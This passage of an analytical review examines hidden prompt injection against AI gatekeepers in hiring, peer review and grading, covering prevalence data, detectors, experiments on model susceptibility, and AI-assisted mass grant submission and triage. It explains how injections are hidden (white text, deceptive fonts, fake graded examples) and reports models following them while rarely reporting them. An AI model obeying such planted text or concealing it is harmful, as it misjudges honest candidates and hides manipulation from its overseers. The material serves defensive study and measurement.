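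Zhang and colleagues took the 100 injected résumés from those that both specialised detectors had already caught, so the test doesn't measure how much better those detectors are. It does support their main point that a defender has to check for hidden text before the file is converted to plain text.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) reached the same conclusion in *CrackedPDFs*, using 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard again had low recall when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used information about how each file drew its text did much better, correctly classifying 95.9% of a test set in which half the files were injected. But if its errors were split evenly between injected and harmless files, its precision would be only about 19% in a pool where 1% of files were injected.

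In Thienpreecha and Subramanian's experiment, a simple model that used only the text got a perfect score, but failed checks designed to reveal whether it relied on artefacts of how the researchers built the dataset. A vendor's detector could do equally well on the vendor's own examples and fail on real applications. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say their results don't establish that their better detector would be robust in the real world.

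Murray's tool, PhantomLint, avoids most false alarms by requiring two signs of manipulation. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known prompts. For each match, it draws that part of the page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. If OCR doesn't find the suspicious words, the tool reports them as hidden. The second step matters because a paper about prompt injection, such as Murray's own, may print several prompts in plain view. Because OCR can read faint text that a person would miss, the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running it.

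PhantomLint's false positive rate was about 0.092%, or roughly nine false alarms per 10,000 legitimate documents. But in its standard setup, it searches for passages similar to a short list of commands and praise, so it would probably miss most hidden lists of skills. This makes it more suitable for a journal than for an employer.

### The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025

The rate of prompt injection rose and then fell in the data from Zhang and colleagues, although they say in their abstract that it has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the applicant tracking data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then dropped to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the newer set, the share also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late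 2025.

The rise and the fall were each about half a percentage point, which is probably too large to be explained by chance. If the applicant tracking résumés were spread evenly over the 13 half-years, each half-year would contain about 8,700, and random variation could move a 1% rate by about 0.2 percentage points either way.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants to try it in 2024, and that fear of being caught discouraged them later. Applicants could also have switched to methods the detector misses, or the mix of employers in the data could have changed. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

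The number of manipulated résumés kept growing even as the rate fell. Kingery reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025 and describes the trend as accelerating. With the rate down by about a third, a sevenfold increase would mean that hireEZ's matching product was handling roughly ten times as many résumés. The extra cases burden reviewers, but they came from growth in applications, not from applicants becoming more likely to hide text.

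### One percent or 41 percent

The press cites a much larger figure from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), which reported that 41% of 1,200 US job seekers "admit to using prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters". Of those who had not, 52% said they were considering it. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) adds that the practice was most common in IT (65%) and in banking or finance (54%).

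Greenhouse sells hiring software and recommends identity verification in its announcement, so it benefits when employers worry about fraud. That alone doesn't make the survey wrong, but the announcement also omits the wording of the question, which is a bigger problem. Many people have never heard of prompt injection, so some respondents may have been thinking of adding visible keywords or asking a chatbot to tailor a résumé.

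Another difference is that the survey counts people who say they have ever used hidden text, while the hireEZ study counts résumés that contain it. Someone who tried it once and then sent fifty ordinary résumés would count fully in the survey but barely affect the hireEZ figure. This can explain only part of the gap. If everyone sent the same number of résumés, the 41% of applicants would have to hide text in only about one résumé in 41 to produce a 1% rate. People who have added hidden text to a file seem more likely to keep using it, as did a graduate in The Star's article who sent her altered résumé to about 30 employers.

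Greenhouse told the New York Times that about 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, which is close to hireEZ's figure. In Greenhouse's survey, 22% of hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompt injections, which also fits a low rate. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who has received 100 résumés has a 63% chance of having received at least one that does, though most managers would never notice it.

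ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, around 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star. That count may include harmless text, such as leftovers from templates, but harmless text alone is unlikely to explain why the rate is higher than in the hireEZ study. There, the first-stage rules flagged about 2% of résumés, including the roughly half that the LLM then dismissed as accidents. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants or use stricter rules.

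In the earlier base-rate example, only about 31% of the detector's flags were correct when 1% of résumés were manipulated. If 41% were manipulated, 97% of its flags would be correct, and an employer could reasonably reject applicants on a flag alone. The measured 1% is the better starting point, and an employer can refine it by having someone check a random sample of its own files.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

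Researchers have used the same trick on peer reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints (manuscripts posted publicly before peer review) on the server arXiv, most of them in computer science. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, and Columbia University in the United States. The authors used white text or tiny fonts to tell any AI reader to praise the paper or leave out its weaknesses.

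Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, and another two did both. The remaining three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts were almost identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) traces the practice to a researcher's social media post from November 2024. This fits the earliest date in Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, which describes a paper that went online in December 2024. The magazine also reports that Nature independently found 18 preprints, with authors at 44 institutions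 in 11 countries.

Unlike the hireEZ study, these searches can't show how common the practice is. Lin calls the 18 papers a lower bound. Authors could add a prompt to the version they submit for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly, and outsiders can't search a conference's submission system. Searches of four other preprint servers, covering mainly psychology, biology, medicine and the social sciences, found no hidden prompts.

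Every prompt in Lin's list is a command, whereas commands were rare in the résumés. One likely reason is that hidden keywords can help a résumé match a list of requirements, while reviewers of research papers have no such list. The search method also contributed, because Lin looked for phrases that give orders and would not have found papers with hidden extra content but no command.

### Were the authors catching dishonest reviewers?

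One author, a professor at KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the prompt in one paper was inappropriate and that the authors would withdraw the paper from ICML. Another, a professor at Waseda, defended hidden prompts as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The Waseda professor argued that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI to evaluate papers, and that a prompt only an AI would read acts as a check on those who do it anyway.

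The concern about reviewers was justified. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that ICML, which had set its own trap prompts, rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had broken its rules on LLMs. But the argument works only where reviewers are banned from using LLMs, and policies vary. Lin cites a study of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

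Lin's main reply is that a genuine trap would not help the author. For example, it could tell the AI to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer without raising the score. Murray found a preprint that came close to this, with a hidden prompt asking any AI reviewer to include a particular unusual phrase and change nothing else, so that the authors could detect AI use. A request for praise makes a poor trap even if the author is sincere, because a favourable review doesn't prove that an AI wrote it, and an author who receives one has little reason to complain to the conference.

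ICML's *Publication Ethics* makes the same distinction. A statement added in July 2025 classes a hidden prompt intended to win a favourable review as scientific misconduct, but accepts one that only detects AI use. The organisers compare the first kind to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer is not allowed to take it. Software that reports hidden text can't tell the two kinds apart by itself, so someone has to read the text to see what it is meant to do.

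There is less agreement about how serious the offence is. In the first version of the analysis, Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct and said that the self-serving wording indicated an intent to manipulate. The version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026 calls it a "questionable research practice" and allows that some authors may have copied a prompt naively. This lesser label is reasonable for an author who pasted in a line from social media without much thought, but it is harder to defend for the three papers with detailed outlines, because an author who read one would almost certainly understand its purpose.

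ICML learned about hidden prompts in submissions only after it had chosen the papers for its 2025 conference. A preliminary investigation found them in a handful of accepted papers. The organisers contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board, but did not reject the papers, because the event was about a week away and the authors had probably already arranged their travel. A scan at submission would have found the prompts months earlier, when rejecting the papers was still practical.

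## Whether hidden text changes the AI's verdict

ICML's organisers could call a hidden prompt misconduct without knowing whether it had worked, but a defender deciding how much to spend on the problem needs to know. In experiments, some leading models of early 2026 graded papers almost as if the hidden command weren't there, while older and smaller models followed it nearly every time.

### Six experiments side by side

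Two of the experiments tested AI graders. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) at the Wharton School had AI models score papers from 0 to 10, with and without an injected command to give full marks. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of text to students' answers: handwritten commands, commands that a second AI refined over several rounds, and a long series of invented examples in which every answer got full marks whatever its quality.

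Three other studies tested AI as a peer reviewer. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) hid a recommendation to accept in a urology paper. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) hid a request for rejection in manuscripts each AI had first accepted, and a request for acceptance in those it had first rejected. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a font that showed people harmless text while software extracted a command.

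In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an AI rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. They added a sentence that either praised the candidate or told the AI how to rank the candidate.

| Experiment | What the AI judged | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjura and colleagues | 144 student and research papers, in about 40,000 trials | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2; also GPT-4o mini | Average rise of 2.6 percentage points for the first three, nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini |
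| Li, Filippov and colleagues | 100 student answers to each of 30 questions | GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, two small open models | Score rose in 56.9% of attempts |
| Choi and colleagues | Four versions of one paper, 30 runs per condition | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini | Acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | 180 medical manuscripts | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 | Verdict flipped in 84.4% of 720 cases |
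| Li, Xiong and colleagues | 898 AI conference papers | 12 models from five companies | Share of low-scoring papers lifted to 8 out of 10 or more: 0.3–5% with GPT-5.4, 63–69% with Gemini 3 Flash |
| Baxi and colleagues | Pools of ten résumés | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 | A lone manipulator among equals rose 0.6 to 4.2 places |

The Wharton average of 2.6 percentage points is about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. That could matter for a paper just below a cutoff, but not for many others. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable than the average suggests. Its scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when a long injection was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed no effect large enough to matter in practice.

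### Model family and generation

The choice of model explains more of the disagreement than anything else. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested four generations of OpenAI's smaller models on papers from the NeurIPS conference that had originally scored below 8. The hidden command raised 94% of these papers to at least 8 with GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. The figure fell to 53% with GPT-4.1 mini, 8% with GPT-5 mini and zero with GPT-5.4 mini. The zero may partly reflect harsh grading, because GPT-5.4 mini scored almost every paper below 8 without the command. Its scores still rose for 22% of the papers when the command was added.

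Google's small models barely improved over a similar period. The command lifted 69% of low-scoring NeurIPS papers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 65% with Gemini 3 Flash and 63% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the experiment, released in May 2026. It lifted none with Claude Haiku 4.5, released seven months earlier, so a newer model is not necessarily more resistant.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools, reports similar results. On one of its measures, planted instructions succeeded in 41.9% of runs with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in 8.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 followed them about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, so greater capability doesn't guarantee resistance either.

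The most alarming figures come from models that the leading companies have since replaced. Choi and colleagues used three small models that were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and Tomazini and colleagues ran their tests in July and August 2025. Neither result is a fair estimate for a leading model of 2026. Both are still relevant to an institution whose vendor uses an older or cheaper model, which can be tempting for screening several hundred thousand résumés.

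Evidence on the models of autumn 2026 is limited. The newest model in the six experiments is the May release of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In November, *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) described an informal test in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prepared answers to an algebra quiz. The PDF contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the extra problem. Solving a harmless problem is very different from inflating a grade, so this is weak evidence about gatekeepers, but it gives no reason to assume that newer models ignore hidden text.

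### What the headline figures count

The experiments also had very different acceptance rates without hidden text. The models in the urology experiment never recommended acceptance, even for the version with no planted flaws, while those in Tomazini and colleagues' experiment accepted between 82% and 98% of manuscripts. One likely reason is that the urology models could recommend minor revisions, while Tomazini and colleagues classified every recommendation as accept or reject. Going from minor revisions to acceptance is a smaller change than going from rejection to acceptance.

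A high baseline acceptance rate can make an attack look stronger than it is. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reported acceptance rates of up to 100% with hidden prompts, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. For those models, a hidden prompt could raise the acceptance rate by less than five percentage points.

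Tomazini and colleagues' 84.4% figure has a related problem. The models accepted most manuscripts at first, so in 643 of the 720 cases the hidden text pushed for rejection, which a dishonest author would not want. In the other 77 cases it pushed for acceptance, and the verdict changed in 58 of them, or 75%. Some of those changes may have been chance, since the researchers did not rerun unaltered manuscripts to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

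When the researchers told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, flips towards acceptance fell from 75% to 40% (58 to 31 of 77 cases), while flips towards rejection fell only from 86% to 81%. The overall flip rate fell from 84.4% to 76.8%, and the researchers concluded that a warning doesn't meaningfully help. The warning seems to have been more useful against authors trying to get their own papers accepted than the overall figure suggests, although 77 cases across four models is a small sample.

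Stricter instructions gave less protection in the urology experiment. Two of the three models still recommended acceptance every time when the prompt encouraged criticism. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it gave higher scores and recommended minor revisions for every manuscript. Hidden text also made the reviews less useful to a human editor. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw in the methods section fell from 56% to 26%.

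Li, Filippov and colleagues counted any increase in a student's score, however small, as a success. A grader whose scores vary a little between runs would produce some of these successes by chance. Their 56.9% and Wharton's 2.6 points therefore measure different things, and both could be true of the same grader. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also reports the size of the increase, from a small test in which GPT-4.1 graded 100 ninth-grade essays without any protection. An injected command added an average of 6.4 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least two points.

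*ResumeShield* uses a definition closer to what an employer cares about. An attack succeeds if the screener obeys the command, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the candidate moves into the top category. Its undefended screener failed in every case, but it was a simulation programmed to obey certain commands. The result therefore doesn't show how often a real model would fail.

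### Wording, position and file format

Longer and more forceful injections generally worked better. In Wharton's tests, a long paragraph had more than twice the effect of a single sentence on the most capable models tested, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. Adding a sentence of praise to a résumé improved its rank with GPT-4o mini 7% of the time, while adding a command did so 60% of the time. Repetition made no consistent difference in Li, Xiong and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3 Flash.

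A model that resists one kind of manipulation can also be vulnerable to another. Commands raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades in fewer than 10% of attempts, and slightly lowered them on some questions. The invented grading examples raised its grades in 20% to 72% of attempts, depending on the question set. Real grading systems often include marked sample answers to show the AI how strict to be, and the invented examples exploit the same mechanism without telling the AI to do anything.

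The refined commands did worse than the handwritten ones overall. Li, Filippov and colleagues attribute this to the second AI's limited feedback: it was told how much the score changed but not why an attempt had failed. This suggests that an institution can slow down this kind of probing by returning only a score, although honest students would also get no explanation.

The effect of an injection's position also varied by model, so defenders can't turn it into a general rule. Injections at the end of a document had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but the end was the most effective position with Gemini 3 Flash, raising the scores of 91% of low-scoring papers. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on longer papers, but the effect of length is hard to separate from the type of paper, because the longer ones were professional research and the shorter ones were student work.

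All of this assumes that the hidden text reaches the model. Baxi and colleagues supplied résumés as raw text, which guaranteed that it did. In practice, that depends on the software that opens the file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) found that markitdown and python-docx, two tools that extract text from Word documents, pass hidden passages on as ordinary content. A gatekeeper that received only page images would not receive text that doesn't appear in them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that different PDF programs can also read the same file differently. Two employers using the same model could therefore reach different verdicts on the same manipulated résumé.

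### The hidden text that applicants actually use

Almost all these experiments tested commands or praise, but more than 90% of the manipulated résumés in the hireEZ data used hidden text to add skills, experience or other content instead. Zhang and colleagues expect such content to work more reliably than commands, but they did not measure its effect.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of AI agents, offers some indirect evidence. Models used a planted goal far more often when it seemed relevant to the user's request, and GPT-5.5 did so in 54% of such cases. A hidden list of skills is highly relevant to a decision about who is qualified, so a model that ignores every hidden command might still count those skills.

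A model that resists hidden commands can still be swayed by visible persuasion. The hidden command never got GPT-5.4 mini to give a low-scoring paper an 8, but Li, Zhang and colleagues raised the same model's acceptance ratings by 0.88 points out of ten by openly rewriting abstracts, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.31. According to Yang and colleagues, reframing how the AI reviewer understands a paper works much better than polishing the paper's surface. An institution that has tested its gatekeeper only against hidden commands has tested for a fairly small part of the problem.

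### One manipulating applicant or many

Only a few candidates can rank near the top, so a trick's value depends on how many others use it. When all ten candidates in Baxi and colleagues' experiment had five years of experience, adding one sentence to a résumé moved it up about four places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2. Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, and the manipulated résumé usually finished at or near the top. With GPT-4o mini, adding praise moved the résumé up 0.6 places, while adding a command moved it up 2.4.

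The researchers also mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had only five years. Stronger résumés limited the effect of praise, and Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. "Occasionally" seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2, where a command in a weaker candidate's résumé raised that candidate by 6.5 places on average. The weaker group's average starting rank was 8 at worst, so the manipulator's average final rank must have been 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the more experienced candidates. With GPT-4o mini, the average gain was 2.6 places.

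The advantage from manipulating a résumé shrank as more candidates did it, and it was close to zero once about 80% did. It has to reach zero when everyone does it, because candidates in the same ranking cannot all move up.

This is little comfort to an employer at the rates found in practice. If 1% of applicants independently hide text, a manipulator in a pool of ten has a 91% chance of being the only one. Most manipulators would therefore compete under the conditions in which the trick works best. Widespread manipulation can also harm honest applicants, since every place one person gains is a place someone else loses. If eight of ten candidates manipulate and gain an average of half a place each, the two honest candidates lose an average of two places each. Baxi and colleagues did not measure losses to honest applicants, so their size in a real pool is unclear.

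These effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. The experiment used one job advertisement and two models, and treated years of experience as the only difference in quality. Real applicants differ in many more ways, which could make a single sentence matter less. But shortlisting often means choosing between nearly equal candidates, and that is where praise had its largest effects in the experiment.

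### Resistance that raises no alarm

In the Wharton trials, frontier models almost never reported an injection, even when they ignored it. They graded manipulated papers in roughly 34,500 trials, and their output mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of them, or about 480. The rate was between 2.6% and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. It was 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model whose grades moved least.

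The models may have failed to mention the long injection partly because it included an instruction not to. They mentioned it only 0.6% of the time. But even with the short injection, which had no such instruction, that figure was only 2.3%.

GPT-4o mini never mentioned an injection, even though its grades rose by nearly 20 percentage points. A report that doesn't mention an injection can therefore come from a model that ignored the hidden command or from one that followed it. If 100 of 10,000 applications contained hidden commands, a gatekeeper that reported 1.4% of those 100 would alert the employer to one or two.

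Asking the model to report hidden recommendations helps, but how much depends on the model. When Tomazini and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4 reported the hidden text in 98.8% of manuscripts, DeepSeek-V3 in 61.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 45.5% and GPT-4 in none. But a model could report the hidden text and still follow it. DeepSeek-V3 changed its verdict in 99.4% of cases, so it must have done both in at least 60%. Even Claude Opus 4 did both in more than a third. An institution that receives such a report should discard both the hidden text and the AI's verdict.

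Successful manipulation sometimes leaves more evidence than a failed attempt. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that when AI graders obeyed a command, their reasoning often mentioned following new instructions. An institution that keeps this reasoning can search it for such mentions, but would miss failed attacks and those that worked without a recognisable command.

In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in hospital discharge letters that led the model Gemma-3-27B to leave diseases out of its summaries. An AI judge that read only the summaries flagged 2 of 50 manipulated cases with one version of the attack, and two physicians who checked a sample of the answers flagged almost none. When the judge instead read a plain-language description of the model's internal activity, it flagged 49 of 50. The method was much weaker against some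 other attacks, catching 7 of 50 in one condition. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an institution renting a commercial model normally doesn't have.

If a model ignores hidden text and gives the correct grade without reporting the text, there is no record of the attempt. The institution then misses an early sign that someone is testing the system and may return with a different method. To catch these attempts, the institution has to check the file itself for hidden text and log what it finds, even when the verdict was right.

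## Mass submission and the pressure on grant review

Scanning files for hidden text doesn't help a funder that receives more honest proposals than its reviewers can read. A panel with 40 hours for discussion can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but less than 10 minutes on each of 250.

The funder can recruit more reviewers, raise the cutoff, or have staff or an AI reject weak proposals before the panel meets. All of this affects honest applicants too. Reviewers with less time check fewer claims. With a higher cutoff, more good proposals narrowly miss it. If an AI does the triage, it can reject an application after a single reading.

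The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, has already reached this point. Its 91 panels meet once to shortlist applicants and again to interview them. In a letter to researchers, ERC (2026) says this process worked well when each panel had between 50 and 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250. The ERC has added panel members, but a panel that grows too large stops working as a group.

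A rise in applications can also lead to further rises. A researcher who needs weeks to write a proposal will skip calls with poor odds. AI agents that write and submit proposals remove that restraint. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London (UCL), says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". When applying takes so little effort, even a 5% chance is worth taking, and as success rates fall, researchers have more reason to apply everywhere. The ease of applying also helps people with weak proposals who hope for a lenient reviewer.

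### Growth at twelve funders

The broadest figures come from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders and universities work. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises a 2026 Nature article by Rees and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director. The article is based on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same schemes, applications grew by about 34% between 2024 and 2025.

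Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Wilsdon thinks AI probably explains a significant part of the increase, because it began soon after ChatGPT launched. The Nature article, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), is more cautious and says it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI use relates to the changes. The wide range in growth supports this caution, since applicants to both fellowships could use the same chatbots.

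Money is one rival explanation. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points to tighter finances in Britain, with fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win particular grants. Rule changes are another. *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (Research POP, 2026) reports that the ERC received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round. But the ERC had also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their PhD, instead of two to seven, and applications from outside the EU had increased.

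The projected success rate for those grants fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, partly because there are fewer awards. The new call offers at most 373 grants, while the earlier rate implies about 420.

None of these figures shows why people applied. A total of a thousand applications could come from a thousand newcomers who each applied once or from a hundred people who each applied ten times, and it doesn't show whether anyone applied mainly to learn how the funder decides. Applications per person would be more informative, and funders can count them from their own records.

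The evidence on quality is mixed. Times Higher Education reports that only 5% of applications in the RoRI analysis fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Rees calls this "quality compression", in which weak proposals improve while the best stay about the same, so reviewers find it harder to tell them apart. Since 2018 was four years before ChatGPT, AI may account for only part of the change. The Robertson Trust, a Scottish charitable funder, had the opposite experience. Its *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026) explains that the trust paused the scheme for most new applicants in May after demand rose, AI-generated applications became more common and quality fell. Perhaps experienced researchers used AI to polish proposals they would have written anyway, while charities used it to submit bids they would not otherwise have attempted.

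### AI-written text and who wins

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northwestern University, links signs of AI writing to funding decisions. The researchers obtained every proposal, funded or not, that two large US universities had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They also analysed all the awards the two agencies had published.

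The researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from 2021 with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in each later abstract an LLM had modified. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15%.

At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement (75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement (25th percentile). At NSF, the researchers found no significant relationship. They compared each investigator's proposals with the same person's other proposals, so the NIH result doesn't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. It still doesn't prove that AI caused the success, because investigators may, for example, use AI most on the proposals they work hardest on.

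Proposals with more AI involvement also resembled recently funded work more closely. Among published awards, the same increase in AI involvement went with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. To check whether AI had only made the language more uniform, Qian and colleagues remeasured the 2021 abstracts after the AI had rewritten them and found almost no change, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more similar. The Northwestern Innovation Institute suggests that NIH may reward this similarity more because it favours incremental, clearly feasible projects.

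This makes similarity a weaker warning sign for defenders. Two proposals may look alike because one group wrote both, or because two honest investigators asked similar models how to appeal to the same funder.

### Six applications a year

NIH has responded by accepting at most six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year, starting with the round of 25 September 2025. Renewals, revisions and resubmissions count toward the limit, while training and conference grants are exempt. NIH (2025) cites evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

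If a weak proposal has a 5% chance of funding, six independent tries give roughly a 26% chance of at least one award (1 − 0.95⁶), and forty tries would give 87%. The cap therefore removes much of the advantage of mass submission within a year, but it resets every January, and 18 tries over three years would raise the chance to 60%. The true chances are probably lower in every case, because one person's proposals tend to share weaknesses.

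The cap does little to limit the total number of applications. NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators, since most never submit more than six applications a year. The total could still grow if thousands of people each submitted one more application while staying within the limit.

A cap also depends on reliable identities. Investigators have employers and publication records, so a funder can count each person's applications with some confidence. A college facing bursts of fake enrolments cannot do this. A researcher could still submit under a colleague's name, but the colleague would then be formally responsible for the grant.

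Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv has also capped individual submissions. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sometimes limits universities instead. One of its doctoral schemes allowed each organisation a single application as lead. Salmon notes that this moves work onto universities, which have to choose between their own researchers. A review commissioned by UKRI reports anecdotal evidence that universities may have less experience of selection and may choose badly.

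### The ERC's ban and its reversal

The ERC tried to limit new applications from people whose earlier proposals had failed. It gives proposals that miss the shortlist a B or, for weaker ones, a C. Under its existing rules, a B excludes the applicant from the next year's call and a C from the next two. On 16 April 2026 the ERC announced that each exclusion would last a year longer. Its president, Maria Leptin, wrote that asking applicants to think carefully about timing had done little, and that no less painful measure was available.

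A ban of this kind targets repeat applications that might succeed by chance because a panel's scores are noisy. Under it, an applicant who received a B every time could apply once every three years instead of every two. The longer wait also slows learning. But the same noise that makes retrying worthwhile ensures that panels will misjudge some good applicants, who then have to wait too.

More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the change. They argued that it would discourage bold ideas and particularly hurt young researchers and those from countries with weaker funding systems, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. The signatories also asked for another €500 million for the ERC's budget. On 29 April, thirteen days after the announcement, the ERC restored the old rules for grants to individual researchers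 and kept wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants, which fund teams (ERC, 2026).

The reversal did not solve the original problem. EU-Büro's *ERC work programme 2027* explains that the same work programme had widened eligibility, so the ERC let more people apply without the longer bans that might have offset the increase. The ERC has not settled the rules for 2028. Bart De Strooper, a neuroscientist who spoke to The Transmitter, thinks the fundamental problem is underfunding, which no reapplication rule can fix.

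British researchers have had a similar argument. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*, a critic warns that resubmission limits "create single points of failure" in research careers. A UKRI spokesperson replies that applicants who use the assessment process to improve their proposals over several rounds put extra pressure on assessors. The revisions that researchers see as the way to improve a rejected proposal also give funders more versions to read.

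### AI in grant review in 2026

Major funders officially give AI little say in their decisions. In 2023, NIH barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI on applications. British reviewers are still barred from using it in assessment, according to the careers site Academic Jobs. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures to speed up decisions, including desk rejection by its own staff and interviews for higher-risk awards. For AI, it planned only a retrospective trial comparing a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a UKRI-funded project that simulates panels with AI in four roles, including the triage of low-quality proposals.

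CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of academic cybersecurity researchers, had already gone further. In June 2026, it invited proposals for projects worth up to £50,000 each. CRANE (2026) allowed applicants to use AI and warned that it might use AI itself "in initial assessment of proposals". It promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking. Each member could lead only one proposal.

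*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported on 25 September that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person read them. Ten days later, CRANE promised to reassess every application, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The call had suggested research topics including how to maintain "meaningful human control", and had promised that the panel would have the final word on ranking. The panel did, but only for proposals that the AI had not rejected.

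*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives some idea of what such a screen can miss. In the study, six open-weight models scored 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between pairs of reviewers. Its correlation with individual members of the final panels was 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between pairs of panellists.

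Yusuf suggests that AI scores might help to identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. A screen that removes half the pool is much riskier. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that rejecting the AI's lower half would discard about 31% of the proposals that reviewers placed in their top tenth, compared with 50% if the rejections were random. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate, and larger models than the ones Yusuf tested may be too, but a funder should measure the loss on its own past applications before it lets an AI reject anyone.

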